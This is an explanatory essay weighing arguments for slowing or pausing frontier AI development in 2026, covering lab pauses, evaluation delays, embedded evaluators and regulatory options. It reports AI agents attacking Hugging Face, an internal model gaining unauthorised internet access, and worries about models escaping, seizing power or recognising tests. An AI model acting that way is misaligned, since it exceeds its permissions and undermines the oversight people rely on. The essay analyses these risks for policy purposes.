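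By similar reasoning, Amodei thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone competently or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment then to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of work on them before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

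One of several reasons not to wait much longer is that people may pause too late. Suppose their best guess at D could be wrong by six months in either direction, and companies and governments need four months to agree on a pause and enforce it. To be sure of stopping in time, they would have to start ten months before the date they expect. AI would probably be much less useful then than just before D, so they could not count on getting the full 60 months' worth.

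The systems will also be more dangerous by then. Rodriguez points out that a rule requiring companies to stop at a dangerous level of capability usually takes effect when a model is already close to that level. Because the model already exists, someone could steal it or it might escape. This risk also makes the 15% figure far too low. A late pause that fails is worse than losing 60 months of research, because AI might take power.

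Finally, Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down later, when it matters most. On this view, an early slowdown is valuable both for the research done during it and for making a later pause more likely. Suppose that six slower months now yielded 9 months' worth of alignment research and raised the chance of a later six-month pause from 20% to 50%. If the later pause would yield 60 months' worth of research, the increased chance of it would add an expected 18 months' worth (30% of 60). These probabilities are invented, and an early slowdown might instead use up people's patience and make a later pause less likely.

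Irving also wants to slow down now. In his interview with Reed, he said the careful time for governments to act was "sometime in the past". He described three kinds of action and would have governments attempt all of them:

- Any government can work alone on defences against biological attacks, hacking and perhaps AI persuasion.
- When a company is close to training a very dangerous model, there could be a pause of at least a few months, with resources moved from capabilities to safety. Developers could then use safer algorithms even if they were two to ten times slower.
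- Several countries could agree by treaty on a longer slowdown or pause.

### What slowed down in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its training twice. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that it paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Rodriguez, it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. It then released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said this pause hurt it competitively. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both pauses slowed capability development, but OpenAI made them in response to failures and still released a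 stronger model within a few months of each.

Anthropic, by contrast, presented its delay as a precaution. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

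This does slow progress, but only slightly, and continuing smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. At that pace, a year that included six weeks of no progress at all would still bring about 21 months' worth of progress at the old pace. In September, Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is about a ninth to a quarter of that time. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic had also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

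Transferring staff may matter more than the six weeks. If alignment research is limited mainly by how many people work on it, a hundred more could speed it up even after training resumes.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, its capabilities teams would have to work with the previous model for about two weeks in every 13, while its alignment teams could already use the new one. Amodei has suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. On the same schedule, that would keep capabilities teams one model behind for between about two-thirds and nearly all of the time.

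The wait directly targets the gap between the two kinds of research, which a general slowdown leaves unchanged. But someone would have to decide which research counts as capabilities work. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment have been closely tied to general progress in AI. His example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only with reasoning models. A company could honestly describe a good deal of capabilities research as safety work, and a less honest company could describe even more of it that way.

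### Limits on access, and promises

Other measures limited access without slowing training. Before the summer's calls for a slowdown, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune (2026) reports that officials had found similar capabilities in GPT-5.6. These measures kept the models from some or all customers for a time, but they probably did less to postpone D, because the break-ins of 2026 came from the companies' internal use of AI.

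Anthropic's recent security work is closer to what the second lever requires. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It describes the isolation as protection against theft, but both measures should also make it harder for a model to escape. OpenAI had taken a similar step in August when it confined Astra to more secure research environments.

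The best-known statements of the year did neither. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever were among the signers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers were asking for preparation for a slowdown, not for one to begin.

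In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he doesn't specify what would make this necessary or announce a pause. He believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

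Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, who have much the same access as employees. They could check whether a company that promises to slow down has done so, though they don't slow anything down themselves. As a precedent, regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

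In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, advocated similar steps across the industry, so it too is a promise about oversight. On the day that essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would need adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds. Nobody has yet defined these thresholds in a way an evaluator could test, and OpenAI's models are still not subject to such a limit.

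### Why a single company starts again

A company that pauses alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez explains that a pause will set the company back further as AI takes over more of the research. If OpenAI stops for a month today, its rivals get about a month ahead. If a rival has fully automated its research, its AI might do several months' worth of today's research in that month and become better at research.

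Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. OpenAI's rules allow for this pressure. In 2025 the company said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

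A rival may also be speeding up while others delay. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, the Financial Times reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, credited its faster Gemini releases partly to progress in recursive self-improvement. *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng, relayed the report. If Google keeps going, Anthropic's six-week delay may affect which company leads more than it postpones the earliest D.

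The usual solution is a rule that binds everyone. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, sets out four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause under certain conditions, let a single auditor's tests decide for all of them, or face a legal duty to test and stop. In each version, they would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The pauses of 2026 were all voluntary, and each company judged for itself when it was safe to continue.

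In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks the companies shouldn't set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. The company has since gone public, so it must now also answer to shareholders. Amodei's motives may be sincere, and he too now wants legislation, but Karpf's objection would apply to any chief executive who could drop a promise when keeping it became expensive.

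Legislators would still have to choose what to limit. A rule that takes effect when a model shows dangerous abilities delays only companies that can't prove their models safe, but it relies on tests that models may recognise as tests. A ceiling on the computing power used to train each model needs no such tests, but it would weaken over time because better software gets more from the same chips. If software efficiency kept doubling about every three months, which Davidson and Houlden estimate is the recent pace, a model trained under a fixed ceiling after one year would be roughly as capable as one trained with 16 times the computing power at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the ceiling just to hold capability steady, and they would need to know how fast the companies' secret methods were improving.

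### What slowing down would cost

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warn that a slower pace could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour. They are also unsure that automated research will speed up progress dramatically, given possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips or data. If it doesn't, a strict slowdown would give up large benefits to prevent a surge in progress that would not have happened anyway.

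Irving accepts the trade-off but thinks it favours slowing down. He expects existing models to bring a huge wave of economic growth even if all new training stopped, because people have only begun to learn how to use them. He thinks people would keep finding better uses for them for ten years. This is a better reply to the worry about growth than to the worry about medicine, since some cures may need stronger models, and patients would die while waiting for them.

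Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is defence. People will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, and perhaps to invent new protections. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument has some force, since a defender with last year's model may lose to an attacker with this year's. But it is weaker if everyone slows down together, because the attackers' models would also improve more slowly, and defenders could use the extra time to repair software with the models they had.

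Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict large training runs and dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications available. Verification is central to their plan because the two governments don't trust each other. Irving is more hopeful about the politics than most, since he thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. But he says the company heads want to hear only about slowing down together.

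Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to compete on safety, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the field.

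Fist and Khan recommend preparing now, using policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They want the government to be able to slow automated AI research if the risks become serious, which is close to what the letter's signers requested. Christiano also wants tools for slowing this research, but would have developers slow down while people build them. The difference matters if preparation is slow. If the tools took two years to build and D was one year away, they would be ready a year too late without a slowdown.
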